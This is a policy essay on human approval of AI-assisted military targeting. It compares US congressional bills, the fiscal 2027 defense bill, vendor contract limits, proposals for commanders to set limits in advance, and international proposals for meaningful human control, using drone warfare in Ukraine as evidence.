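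For software like Maven, the most important section of the HALO Act is the definition of the systems it covers. These are autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Those verbs alone would include target-ranking software, but a later section excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Another exception removes systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is to identify potential targets.

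Standalone planning software is therefore almost certainly outside the commander's duty, even if it recommends a thousand strikes a day. The case for covering software that sends fire orders to artillery is stronger, because the software and artillery together could count as a weapon system. The bill does not define "weapon system", so the department would decide what counts, as it does now under the directive. Planning software would still appear in the reports the bill requires every six months on significant operational uses of any of the department's AI. Those reports would assess how well human oversight worked and account for civilian casualties. Congress would therefore be evaluating human approval of Maven's recommendations even though the bill does not require that approval.

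### Beyer's bill

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a four-page U.S. House bill that Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, drafted in July, may cover much more than autonomous weapons. It applies to "any use of force" that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". On an ordinary reading, the second term includes Maven, as well as a weather model that helps a planner choose the hour of a strike. The bill does not define the term or specify how much involvement counts. A secretary who preferred a narrow reading could point to the section's heading, which refers to "weapons systems".

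The bill would require the secretary to set up procedures to identify each commander or operator responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" a use of force. This named approver could be a colonel or a junior operator, since the bill sets no rank or training requirement.

When the armed forces decide to use such a system to kill on purpose, the procedures must also provide for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because of the "or", approval is only one of three ways to comply. Suppose an armed drone under veto control selects a truck, shows it to a supervisor for ten seconds, and fires unless the supervisor presses a button. The supervisor is answering a radio call and never looks at the screen, so nobody approves the strike. The department could still argue that it complied with the bill, because there was human oversight and it had identified the person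 responsible.

The rest of the sentence is vague too. The human takes part in the decision "to use such a system", which might mean the decision to launch the drone that morning. "Intentionally lethal" could leave out an attack meant to destroy a radar, even if its crew is likely to be inside. Beyer's defenders could reply that someone must be responsible for "authorizing" each use of force, so an authorization is implied. That is reasonable, but the secretary writes the procedures and could choose the least demanding option. Congress could settle the matter by requiring an identified commander to approve each target before anyone uses force against it, and by stating that a failure to respond is not approval.

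For the first five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify each target with "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". If a model mistakes a water truck for a missile launcher, a report from someone who has seen the truck could expose the error. But the wording allows weaker checks. An AI-written file that an analyst has edited is not "exclusively" AI-generated, and a department lawyer might argue that a second model counts as "a secondary source".

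A source produced without AI can also be wrong. Checking the school in Minab against the military's outdated record could have satisfied Beyer's rule while confirming the mistake. The rule would be more useful if it required the second source to be recent and independent of the information the recommendation was based on.

Beyer's bill exempts US missile defenses and any other defense system designed to intercept or engage "missiles, munitions, or other weapons" used against the United States or its forces. Speed is a good reason to exempt these systems from individual approvals, but not from naming a responsible officer, which a ship's captain can do before leaving port. "Other weapons" is also very broad, and could extend the exemption to systems that engage tanks. Unlike the HALO Act, Beyer's exemption does not require that the defense be unlikely to kill anyone.

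### How the other bills compare

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, deals most directly with software that only recommends. It classifies "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence use of AI. Before the department could deploy such software in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to determine in writing that it had been through realistic testing and legal review. Under the bill, AI could support a decision to use force but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment".

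The bill requires an identified decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each application. These people must have training in how the software fails, the practical ability to override it and, where technically feasible, access to the basis for its recommendations. The bill does not expressly require them to approve each strike. It is much stricter about autonomous weapons, which it bans with a few exceptions. The department could field another type only if Congress approved it by name, and the approval would expire after three years.

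U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* is more permissive. It defines "ultimate human responsibility" as the ability of a commander or operator to understand a weapon's operational context, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This definition gives that person a veto but does not require their approval. Even the veto applies only "when appropriate given system design", and the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A manufacturer could argue that these qualifications allow a fast weapon with no abort button.

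Kelly's bill offers a better way to learn from errors: a central record of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting. The record would include cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". It would therefore include mistakes that a human reviewer stopped, and that kind of evidence is needed to tell whether approval works.

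Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. This is close to an approval gate, but it applies to weapons and not to the software that recommends targets for them. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a sixth bill, which became the main source for the Senate's version of the NDAA.

| Bill | Does it cover ranking software outside a weapon? | Human role | Fast defenses |
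|---|---|---|---|
| HALO (Schiff) | Only in reports to Congress | Designated commander exercises ultimate control | Exempt if death or serious injury is not foreseeable |
| Beyer | Probably | Named person; oversight, approval or a human in the loop | Exempt |
| Gillibrand | Yes | Accountable decision-maker or chain of them | Supervised local defense against equipment allowed, with certification |
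| Kelly | Yes, as an "artificial intelligence capability" | Ability to supervise, intervene or terminate | Interceptors allowed where human supervision is part of the design |

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's AI language largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and takes substantial parts from Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted that language into the base text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe Kelly's provision as an effort to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

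The draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This would close a gap in the directive, under which a weapon can comply even if nobody exercises any judgment, but it would keep the word "appropriate". Systems would also have to enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft lists the features this involves, including means to supervise and stop the system, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how it selected targets. These features are useful, but none requires approval before a strike.

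The draft would also write the directive's senior reviews into law, addressing the complaint that the department can abolish them by itself. Much of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the office would have more systems to test with a third of its former budget.

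The committee was willing to write a flat rule for nuclear weapons, and its draft prohibits the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties, including Beyer, had sought such a ban in 2023. A flat rule is easier to write for nuclear weapons than for conventional strikes because there are very few nuclear launch decisions and the president makes them, while conventional strikes may require a thousand approvals in a day.

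Even this rule requires a person only for the final decision to launch. It would let AI interpret warning data or recommend which cities and bases to hit. Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, but the committee did not adopt that ban. A president with a few minutes to decide on an attack plan drawn up by software would be in much the same position as a commander approving a strike from a ranked list.

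The House language on AI covers systems that may "materially influence" decisions on the use of force. This is a promising way to define a law's scope, because a program can influence a decision without any connection to a weapon. It fits a ranked target list at headquarters much better than the term "weapon system" does. People would still argue about what "materially" means. A program that moves a building from 900th to third on a list has surely influenced the decision to strike it. It is harder to say the same of a model that drew a box around the building months earlier, although perhaps nobody would have considered the building without that box.

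Outside groups kept pressing for more. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell argued in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) that important gaps in protecting civilians remained. In October, the Center for American Progress called for robust guardrails in the final NDAA (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on its own June bill and the version the House passed on July 22. The House text of the same date is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had unresolved differences. The House text's first two titles, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomy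 for uncrewed ships and networked defenses against small drones, but none of their section headings mentions human judgment or responsibility. That absence proves little, because last year's AI provisions came much later in the act. The June committee draft is therefore the last documented stage for both the "ultimate human responsibility" language and the nuclear ban, and either or both may have been dropped in the negotiations.

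### Approval by contract

Before most of these bills existed, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had tried to secure human control through its supply contract with the department. The contract ruled out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted its suppliers to permit any lawful use, but in late February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without human involvement, but did not oppose such weapons in principle.

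On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March. The department said that it had no plans to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a vendor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The second point has some merit, because voters can remove a president or senator who sets the wrong rule for the use of force, but not a company's chief executive.

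OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. The terms it published bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each engagement, so this term adds little to existing policy. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so weakening the directive later would not loosen the contract. If that is correct, the contract partly solves the problem that the department can rewrite its own rules, but only for OpenAI's models.

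Contracts are a weak way to create an approval gate. The department can switch to a supplier with easier terms, and a company may not be able to see how troops use its model on a classified network. The limits in this dispute concerned weapons that act without people, and Anthropic's terms did not stop a commander from using Claude to help rank targets and then approving the list in a hurry. A statute could set the same minimum for every supplier and for software that the department writes itself.

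### Delay and rigidity

The most serious practical objection is delay. A single commander who went without sleep to approve all 1,000 or so targets on the first day of the Iran war would have had about 86 seconds for each. If the law required the highest-ranking officer to approve every target personally, either the campaign would slow down or the approvals would be meaningless.

The law should let commanders delegate approval to other named officers. Twenty officers, with ten on duty at any time, would have had about 14 minutes per target. Officers can also approve many planned targets before a campaign starts and later check whether anything has changed. For some targets, 14 minutes is still too little, so the law would slow the campaign, and its supporters should admit that they are asking for this. A day's delay in striking a warehouse usually does less harm than hitting the wrong building.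 Delay is more dangerous when a launcher is about to fire, so a law could let the officer on the scene approve that strike.

Beyer's bill would require a report after a year on how much its rules had "prevented or delayed" the use of force. Congress should have that information, but by itself it would make every stopped strike look like a drawback, even one stopped because an officer refused to hit a school. The report would be fairer if it also counted the mistaken recommendations that reviewers caught, using the sort of incident record that Kelly proposes.

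The objection that a statute would be too rigid is harder to answer. Congress writes definitions to fit the weapons it knows about, but weapons change. The HALO Act defines the department's AI Ethical Principles as the version in effect on January 1, 2025. That stops an official from quietly weakening them, but it could also keep an outdated principle in force after everyone agrees on a better one. The bill also has no general waiver for an urgent military need that its drafters did not foresee.

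Congress can reduce this problem by putting the basic duty in the statute and leaving the details to regulations. A law could require a named officer to approve each target that software recommends, and let the department decide what the screen should show for an artillery strike or an air strike. Congress can also fix mistakes in the law through the defense bill it passes every year. Another option is to make rules temporary. Beyer's requirement for a second source would end after five years unless Congress renewed it, and by then there should be evidence on whether it helped.

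A president might also object that Congress cannot tell the commander in chief how to conduct an attack. The Constitution lets Congress make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces", and a general requirement that officers approve strikes looks like such a rule. A law specifying which targets to hit would be much harder to defend, but none of these bills does that. A president could still order a strike on a particular target through an officer willing to approve it.

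## The case for commanders setting limits in advance

A law that requires an officer to approve every target can work only if someone can show the officer each target and get an answer in time. Some military writers think the war in Ukraine has already shown that this isn't always possible. They want a commander to make the main human decision earlier, by setting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. The weapon would then act by itself within those limits.

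Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, takes this view in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's center for the law of war. He calls per-strike approval "effectively dead". Such approval requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and the front in Ukraine often lacks all three.

### Links, time and attention in Ukraine

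The commander of Ukraine's drone forces describes a zone about 25 kilometers deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming is so common there that a pilot flying by video often loses the picture before the drone reaches its target. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot picks on the screen, then flies the drone the rest of the way without help.

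In 2024, AI guidance covered only the last 100 to 1,000 meters of flight, and it was rare. Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones that year, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that only about 10,000, or one in 200, definitely had it. By November 2025, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), jamming had forced pilots to rely on it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though it brings drones only to within a "reasonable radius" of the target. A unit would then need one or two drones per success instead of five to ten.

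These figures are a good reason to want autonomy, but they don't show that human approval is impossible. A pilot who locks on to a tank has approved an attack on that tank. If the link then fails, the pilot can no longer call it off, and at 100 kilometers an hour the last 1,000 meters take 36 seconds. Jamming prevents approval only if it cuts the link before the pilot has seen a target.

Some drones now fly without any link to an operator. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. An operator apparently programmed the flight to the gas station, and software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks picked the final target. *Fully autonomous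 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

Ukraine may have done something similar in 2024. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* relays a drone engineer's account of ten quadcopters that flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," the engineer said of such a drone. According to the engineer, whose account is the only evidence for the attack, pilots who inspected the area afterwards found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck.

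Carey still overstates how far autonomy has advanced. Ukraine's defense ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify the target in the final stage. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (March 2026) described military AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. Carey acknowledges that pilots control some drones through a fiber-optic cable, which can't be jammed. Other drones, such as the Khartiia brigade's Bumblebees, can fly with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), so whether a person approves a strike may depend on how the crew uses the drone that day.

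The Zaporizhzhia strike is awkward for both sides of this argument. A person seems to have chosen a gas station in a city as the destination, and someone trained the software to look for propane tanks. Both were terrible advance decisions, one about place and the other about target class. Supporters of advance limits can say the strike shows which decisions matter most, but critics can reply that making them in advance did nothing to protect the people at the gas station.

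Time and attention can run short even when the link works. Operators in Ukraine report facing more engagements than they can meaningfully review. Carey thinks that approving a machine's targets in seconds often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature".

### Permission by area, time and target class

Carey's proposal starts long before a battle, when testers certify how well each system can carry out each "program", meaning the classes of target it may engage, the rules it applies and how much autonomy it has. A drone might get a high rating for finding tanks in open country and a low one for finding mortar crews in a forest.

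The commander then divides the battlefield into cells on a map and gives each cell a risk classification, a ceiling on autonomy and a time window. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with the right rating may choose and attack its own targets during the time window. The ceiling is lower in a cell with a hospital, where only a drone with a higher rating may choose targets and any other drone needs direct human control.

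The crew loads the map before launch. The drone changes its behavior when it crosses a line or at a set time, so nobody has to reach it by radio. When a window expires, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. This assumes that engineers can make the drone follow its map, which is a separate problem. For example, navigation drifts without GPS, and Carey would bar a drone from acting alone in a cell if its position error is too large for that cell. If the error grows by 20 meters a minute, after ten minutes the drone could be 200 meters from where its computer places it, which is too far if a clinic is 150 meters outside the boundary.

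Every permission would have an author, a rating, a timestamp and an expiry. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the drone's rating was justified. They would be much more likely to answer those questions than to find out what an operator was thinking during a three-second glance at a screen.

The permission is limited to a set time and place, but it does not lapse when the facts change. If a family drives into an empty cell ten minutes after launch, the drone may still attack, and a commander who sees the family on another camera may have no way to stop it. Carey accepts that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work".

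The map could also overload the people who maintain it. A brigade responsible for 10 kilometers of front and 25 kilometers of depth would have 250 cells of one square kilometer. An officer who spent a minute on each would need more than four hours, so he or she could not renew the whole map every two hours. Carey recommends choosing a cell size that people can review properly. Larger cells would take less time to review, but each would be more likely to contain a farmhouse, which would lower the ceiling for the whole cell. Carey would also welcome AI-drafted maps once AI classifies cells better than people do, as long as a human makes the decision, but the commander would then be approving a machine's recommendations again, this time for whole areas.

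### Synthesized Command and Control

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University object to last-minute approval for a different reason. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that a request to approve a strike comes "far too late", because algorithms may already have positioned forces and prioritized targets in ways that narrow the human's choice. Requiring approval at every earlier step would fix this but lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's preferences into the software from the start.

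The SYNTHComm model translates a commander's intent into constraints and weights that a program can apply. The mathematics resembles that of an audio equalizer. A function A(f) describes the system's behavior, sorted by how quickly each part of it changes. The slow parts reflect lasting influences such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the fast parts are reactions to local events. A weighting function W(f) strengthens or weakens each part, and applying it to A(f) gives S(f), the system's resulting behavior. A commander worried about hasty attacks could turn down the fast reactions so that the system keeps closer to its original orders.

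Annett and Giordano's proposal is still a sketch. They do not explain how to turn "hold the bridge but stay away from the market" into values of W(f), and their diagram's caption gives S(f) a different meaning, "supervisory constraints". They also want to use fuzzy logic, which would make control a matter of degree. That may suit the positioning of forces, but the decision to fire a weapon is binary.

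Under SYNTHComm, the commander decides on priorities, acceptable risk, constraints and the conditions for switching between modes of control. The commander makes these decisions during design and configuration, and they persist through the operation. Versions of the model differ on what would end the permission these decisions give. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025), designating and engaging targets still required "immediate human evaluation and approval", and supervisors could halt the system. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) requires human checkpoints when an operation reaches set escalation thresholds. The Breaking Defense essay mentions neither the approval nor the checkpoints, and it sets no expiry for the permission.

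The 2025 version is the easiest to defend because it addresses the complaint about late decisions. Commanders would shape the ranking before it starts and still make the final decision to approve the target.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, outlines a simpler scheme in *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published in Engelsberg Ideas. A commander assigns weights to considerations such as military effect and civilian harm, the system logs them, and that commander is accountable for the result. Suppose destroying a missile launcher is worth 30 points and each expected civilian death subtracts 12. The system attacks if it expects two deaths and holds fire if it expects three. An investigator can read those numbers, which is an advantage. But the commander set the launcher's value at 30 before knowing whether it would be aimed at a city or broken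 down.

### The precedent of missile defense

Commanders already give permission in advance. American air defense units operate under one of three weapons control statuses, and The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes using the same three for autonomous weapons. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. That would be disastrous on a city street, where it could permit firing on a school bus. The essay would allow weapons tight or weapons free for attacks on warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, and require weapons hold in downtown Tehran.

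Ship defenses such as Phalanx are the best-established example of commanders setting limits in advance. Dickinson's *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors* describes the Army's counterpart, C-RAM, which defends against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Carey notes that on ships with the Aegis combat system, the commander selects a "doctrine", a preset mix of autonomy levels for an expected threat. The system then works within that doctrine, and the commander does not approve every intercept.

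Authorizing a ship's missile defenses in advance is easier to justify than letting a drone hunt on its own. An incoming missile has nobody aboard and no civilian use, so identifying it answers most of the legal question. Its speed and course distinguish it from almost everything else over the sea. The defended space is small and moves with the ship, and the crew can watch it and switch the system off when the threat has passed. If the system has to wait for approval and the approval comes too late, the people who authorized its use may die.

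The precedent weakens as these features disappear. An aircraft has people aboard, and debris can fall on the people who live around a base in a town. A drone that hunts trucks 20 kilometers behind the front is looking for vehicles that civilians also drive, and nobody from its own side is there to watch. If it holds fire, its side usually loses an opportunity to attack rather than a ship. The Pentagon's directive sensibly exempts many local defenses from senior review but not a drone like this.

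*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph that favors advance limits, also treats missile defense as a distinct category, closer to human-machine teaming than to autonomous weapons. Deveraux uses mines as another precedent. Mines resemble a hunting drone more closely than missile defense does, because the commander who lays them does not know who will come along. Ships at least have a warning of a declared minefield at sea. A land mine can kill a farmer years after the war it was laid for, which is the best argument for making every permission expire.

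### Proportionality before the facts

A commander who at noon authorizes attacks until two o'clock may know neither the expected civilian harm nor the military advantage, the two sides of the proportionality test. Deveraux replies that commanders already release destructive munitions based on a plan, and that lawful planning by a trained and certified staff is the judgment that policy requires. A cruise missile can fly for an hour, and its launch is still considered deliberate. But the commander who launches it knows its target, which may not be true of a commander who releases a hunting drone.

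Deveraux also argues that a human is always in control, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. This definition of control is too broad, because people also design land mines and decide where to bury them. By that standard, no weapon could ever be out of human control.

Carey's better reply is that distinction and proportionality depend largely on the place. If a commander has good reason to believe that an area has no civilians in it, the expected civilian harm is close to zero for any tank a drone might find there, so the commander can judge all those attacks at once. In a town, the expected harm can change from one street to the next, so a single judgment can't cover every attack.

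Some problems remain even if the cell is empty. Soldiers may surrender or lie wounded beside a vehicle, and the law protects them. A ceasefire may begin. The military advantage of each attack can also shrink, since destroying the tenth truck may matter much less than destroying the first. Limiting the drone to vehicles would reduce the danger to people who have surrendered, and capping the number of attacks would help avoid those that gain little.

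Legal scholars disagree about whether a machine could ever make these judgments. *Double Elevation*, an article on the law of war, defends a law "irreducible to algorithm" that depends on situated judgment. Annett and Giordano similarly wrote in 2025 that the ability to assess proportionality "exists solely within human reasoning", which is hard to reconcile with their later plan to encode intent in weights. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding. In 2014 a commission chaired by Omand concluded that nobody could program autonomous ground weapons to comply with the Geneva Conventions, but he now thinks it should be possible to train AI to act ethically.

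A commander who permits attacks in an empty field does not need to settle this dispute, because the commander personally makes the judgment about civilians. Weights for use in a city do depend on the dispute, because the machine has to estimate the harm and apply the weights. Commanders will be tempted to move from the field to the city. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human decisions about proportional force and sparing civilians.

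Rehearsal could make a commander's advance judgment better informed. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modeled on the document in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. Commanders would first work with the system in simulations that slow down its fast actions and speed up its slow ones, until they understood how it behaves. These rehearsals would be worthwhile even though the comparison with medicine is flawed. Patients accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent.

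### How long a permission can last

Neither these proposals nor the Department of Defense's directive gives a maximum number of hours. The directive leaves the limit to the commander's intentions. A single number would probably be wrong, because the permission depends on facts about a place and should end before those facts are likely to change.

To account for civilians, a commander can base the time limit on how soon people could reach the target after it was last observed. Suppose the nearest village is three kilometers from a field, and a surveillance drone shows the field empty at noon. Someone walking at five kilometers an hour could reach the field in 36 minutes, and a car at 60 kilometers an hour could reach it in three. A half-hour limit is defensible if the fighting has closed the roads, but not if people are still driving on them. The half hour should start at noon, when the drone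 observed the field, even if the commander signs at 12:25. In Minab, a new signature on the day of the strike would not have updated the old record of the school.

Renewal needs the same care as the original authorization. A commander who reviews the situation and signs again makes a new judgment. If the authorization renews automatically unless someone objects, it becomes veto control, and the weapon can keep searching for targets all night while the responsible officer is asleep.

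### Whether it counts as affirmative authorization

A permission given in advance can be affirmative authorization if a commander deliberately grants it, the weapon cannot attack without it, and the weapon stops attacking once it lapses. Carey's scheme can meet these conditions if the "most restrictive mode" means no attack without a person's approval. SYNTHComm meets them in its 2025 form. The Breaking Defense version probably does not, because the weights appear to stay in force until somebody changes them.

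A commander who sets limits in advance authorizes a class of attacks without approving each target, and the broader the class, the less the approval means. A person can think through an authorization to attack "tanks in this field for the next 30 minutes," but "military targets in the eastern district this week" is so broad that approving it is a formality. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose position Devitt reports, insists on effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time, so it would not accept even the narrow authorization for a drone that nobody can reach.

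The case for relying on advance limits alone is much weaker for software that ranks targets at headquarters. A headquarters usually has working communications links, and many of its targets are buildings that will still be there in an hour. If a commander signed a standing permission to strike anything the software ranked above a certain score, each new recommendation could become a strike without anyone looking at it. Advance limits are still useful there because they can rule out areas and types of target before the ranking starts, leaving an officer fewer targets to approve and more time for each.

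## The case for a binding international rule on human control

The flexible standard, the statute and the advance limits are all rules a country makes for its own forces. None of them would have stopped the Russian drones that attacked the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Supporters of a binding international rule also think national rules are hard to keep in wartime. A government that makes its officers spend ten minutes on each target will worry about an enemy that spends ten seconds, and it can quickly drop its own rule. If a treaty held both sides to the same minimum, and both complied, neither would be at a disadvantage for taking the ten minutes.

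Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign for a treaty, argues in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's contract limits is a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a dispute that was partly about whether a vendor should set the limits.

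### What makes control "meaningful"

The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases where a person presses a button because a computer indicates that it is time to do so. States have never agreed on a definition, but in most proposals it depends on whether the person understands the system, knows what is happening at the target, has time to think, and can stop the attack.

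Article 36 asks for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information about how it works and where it will operate, a chance to act in time, and an accountable person. Sharkey, who rejects short veto windows, demands more. He would require the commander to have full awareness of the target area at the time of each attack and to think about whether the target is worth attacking and who else might be hurt.

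In November, in response to a member's question, the German parliament's research service examined when a human's part in a decision amounts to effective and legally sufficient control. Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) groups the criteria under five headings: understanding the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervening, and responsibility. A UN expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), addresses similar issues for lethal autonomous weapons.

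| Proposal | Understanding the system | Knowing the situation | Time | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Accurate information on how it works | Accurate information on the context | Enough to act | Timely intervention |
| Sharkey | Enough to foresee side effects | Full awareness during each attack | Enough to deliberate on each target | Rapid means of aborting |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Training; effects that users can anticipate | A human assesses legal obligations | No requirement | Timely deactivation or self-destruction |

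Time for human review gets the least attention. The UN draft sets no minimum, and the German paper has no separate heading for it. If a definition of human control leaves out time, an officer who understands the software perfectly could meet it with only four seconds to review each building.

### Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control and bans weapons that operate without it. Its September 1 statement to the UN expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists four parts of a draft paragraph on human control that states should keep. A "responsible chain of command" would let a human assess legal duties and ethical considerations. Operators would limit the scale, targets, time, area and number of attacks. Only a human could change the system's target and mission parameters.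 People could also deactivate the weapon.

The third of these is the closest to an authorization gate. It keeps a weapon within its original permission, so a drone sent to attack radars could not switch to trucks on its own. But the drone could still attack one radar after another, because the rule does not require a new approval for each target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, also wants to keep human judgment and control but puts more weight on what a weapon may attack. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not seriously risk breaking the law, since soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals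 would acquire these weapons. ICRC's law blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call on December 3.

The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank does not become a civilian object within a few hours. But a civilian bus carrying troops is a military objective only because of that use. If the troops get off and the bus returns to its ordinary route, a weapon already searching for it may kill the passengers.

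These target rules apply no matter how carefully a person thinks before launching a weapon. A drone that selects propane tanks at a gas station as targets would break them even if a general had spent a week planning its flight. The rules help much less when a person chooses the target from a ranked list, because the missile fired at it does not select its own target.

### Why Washington prefers "judgment"

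American diplomats prefer the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", partly because they think control is the wrong thing to measure. The US white paper of August 2018 argues that the aim should be weapons that carry out commanders' intentions. A missile that steers itself in its last seconds is under less human control than an unguided shell, but it is more likely to hit what the commander intended. A rule that set a fixed minimum of human control could therefore favor the shell.

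The United States also argues that existing law binds the people who use these weapons, so states should first work out how it applies. In 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary commitments that more than 50 states have endorsed. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the US delegate asked for several more years of expert work and for voluntary exchanges about each state's practices, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

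The argument from intention is convincing for the last seconds of a missile's flight. It is weaker for software that nominates targets, because a commander who has never heard of a building has no intention about it until the software recommends it as a target. The software therefore helps form the intention behind the strike.

Britain uses a similar but firmer formula. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and treats weapons without it as unacceptable. But "involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control". The policy accepts either real-time supervision or limits that someone sets before launch, so Carey's drone with its map of cells could meet the requirement.

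In a 2019 paper for the UN talks, Australia described a "system of control" spread across many layers rather than located in one decisive moment. The layers include legal review, testing, training, rules of engagement, targeting procedures and evaluation after use. An advantage of this approach is that it counts keeping target records up to date as control, which is where the error in Minab arose. But people at one layer can rely on another to catch mistakes, as when an officer and an analyst each leave it to the other to check an image.

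### One warehouse under each formula

Suppose software at a headquarters puts a warehouse third on the morning's target list. It has matched trucks in a day-old satellite image with an intercepted phone call and labeled the building a depot for drone parts. An officer looks at the entry for 40 seconds and approves it, and a missile hits the warehouse an hour later. Suppose also that each formula applies to the whole chain, from the software's analysis to the strike, although some do not.

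Sharkey's test would rule this out. The officer has not seen the warehouse as it is now, has had no time to consider who works there, and needs a way to abort the strike if a school bus parks outside. Article 36's test would probably rule it out too, since a day-old image is poor information about the context, and the officer would have to ask for a new one and wait for it.

The ICRC's target rules would allow the strike because a person chose the warehouse, though the ordinary duty to verify the target would still apply. The rules would forbid sending a drone to search the district for depots and attack what it finds, even under human supervision, because a warehouse is a military objective only by its use.

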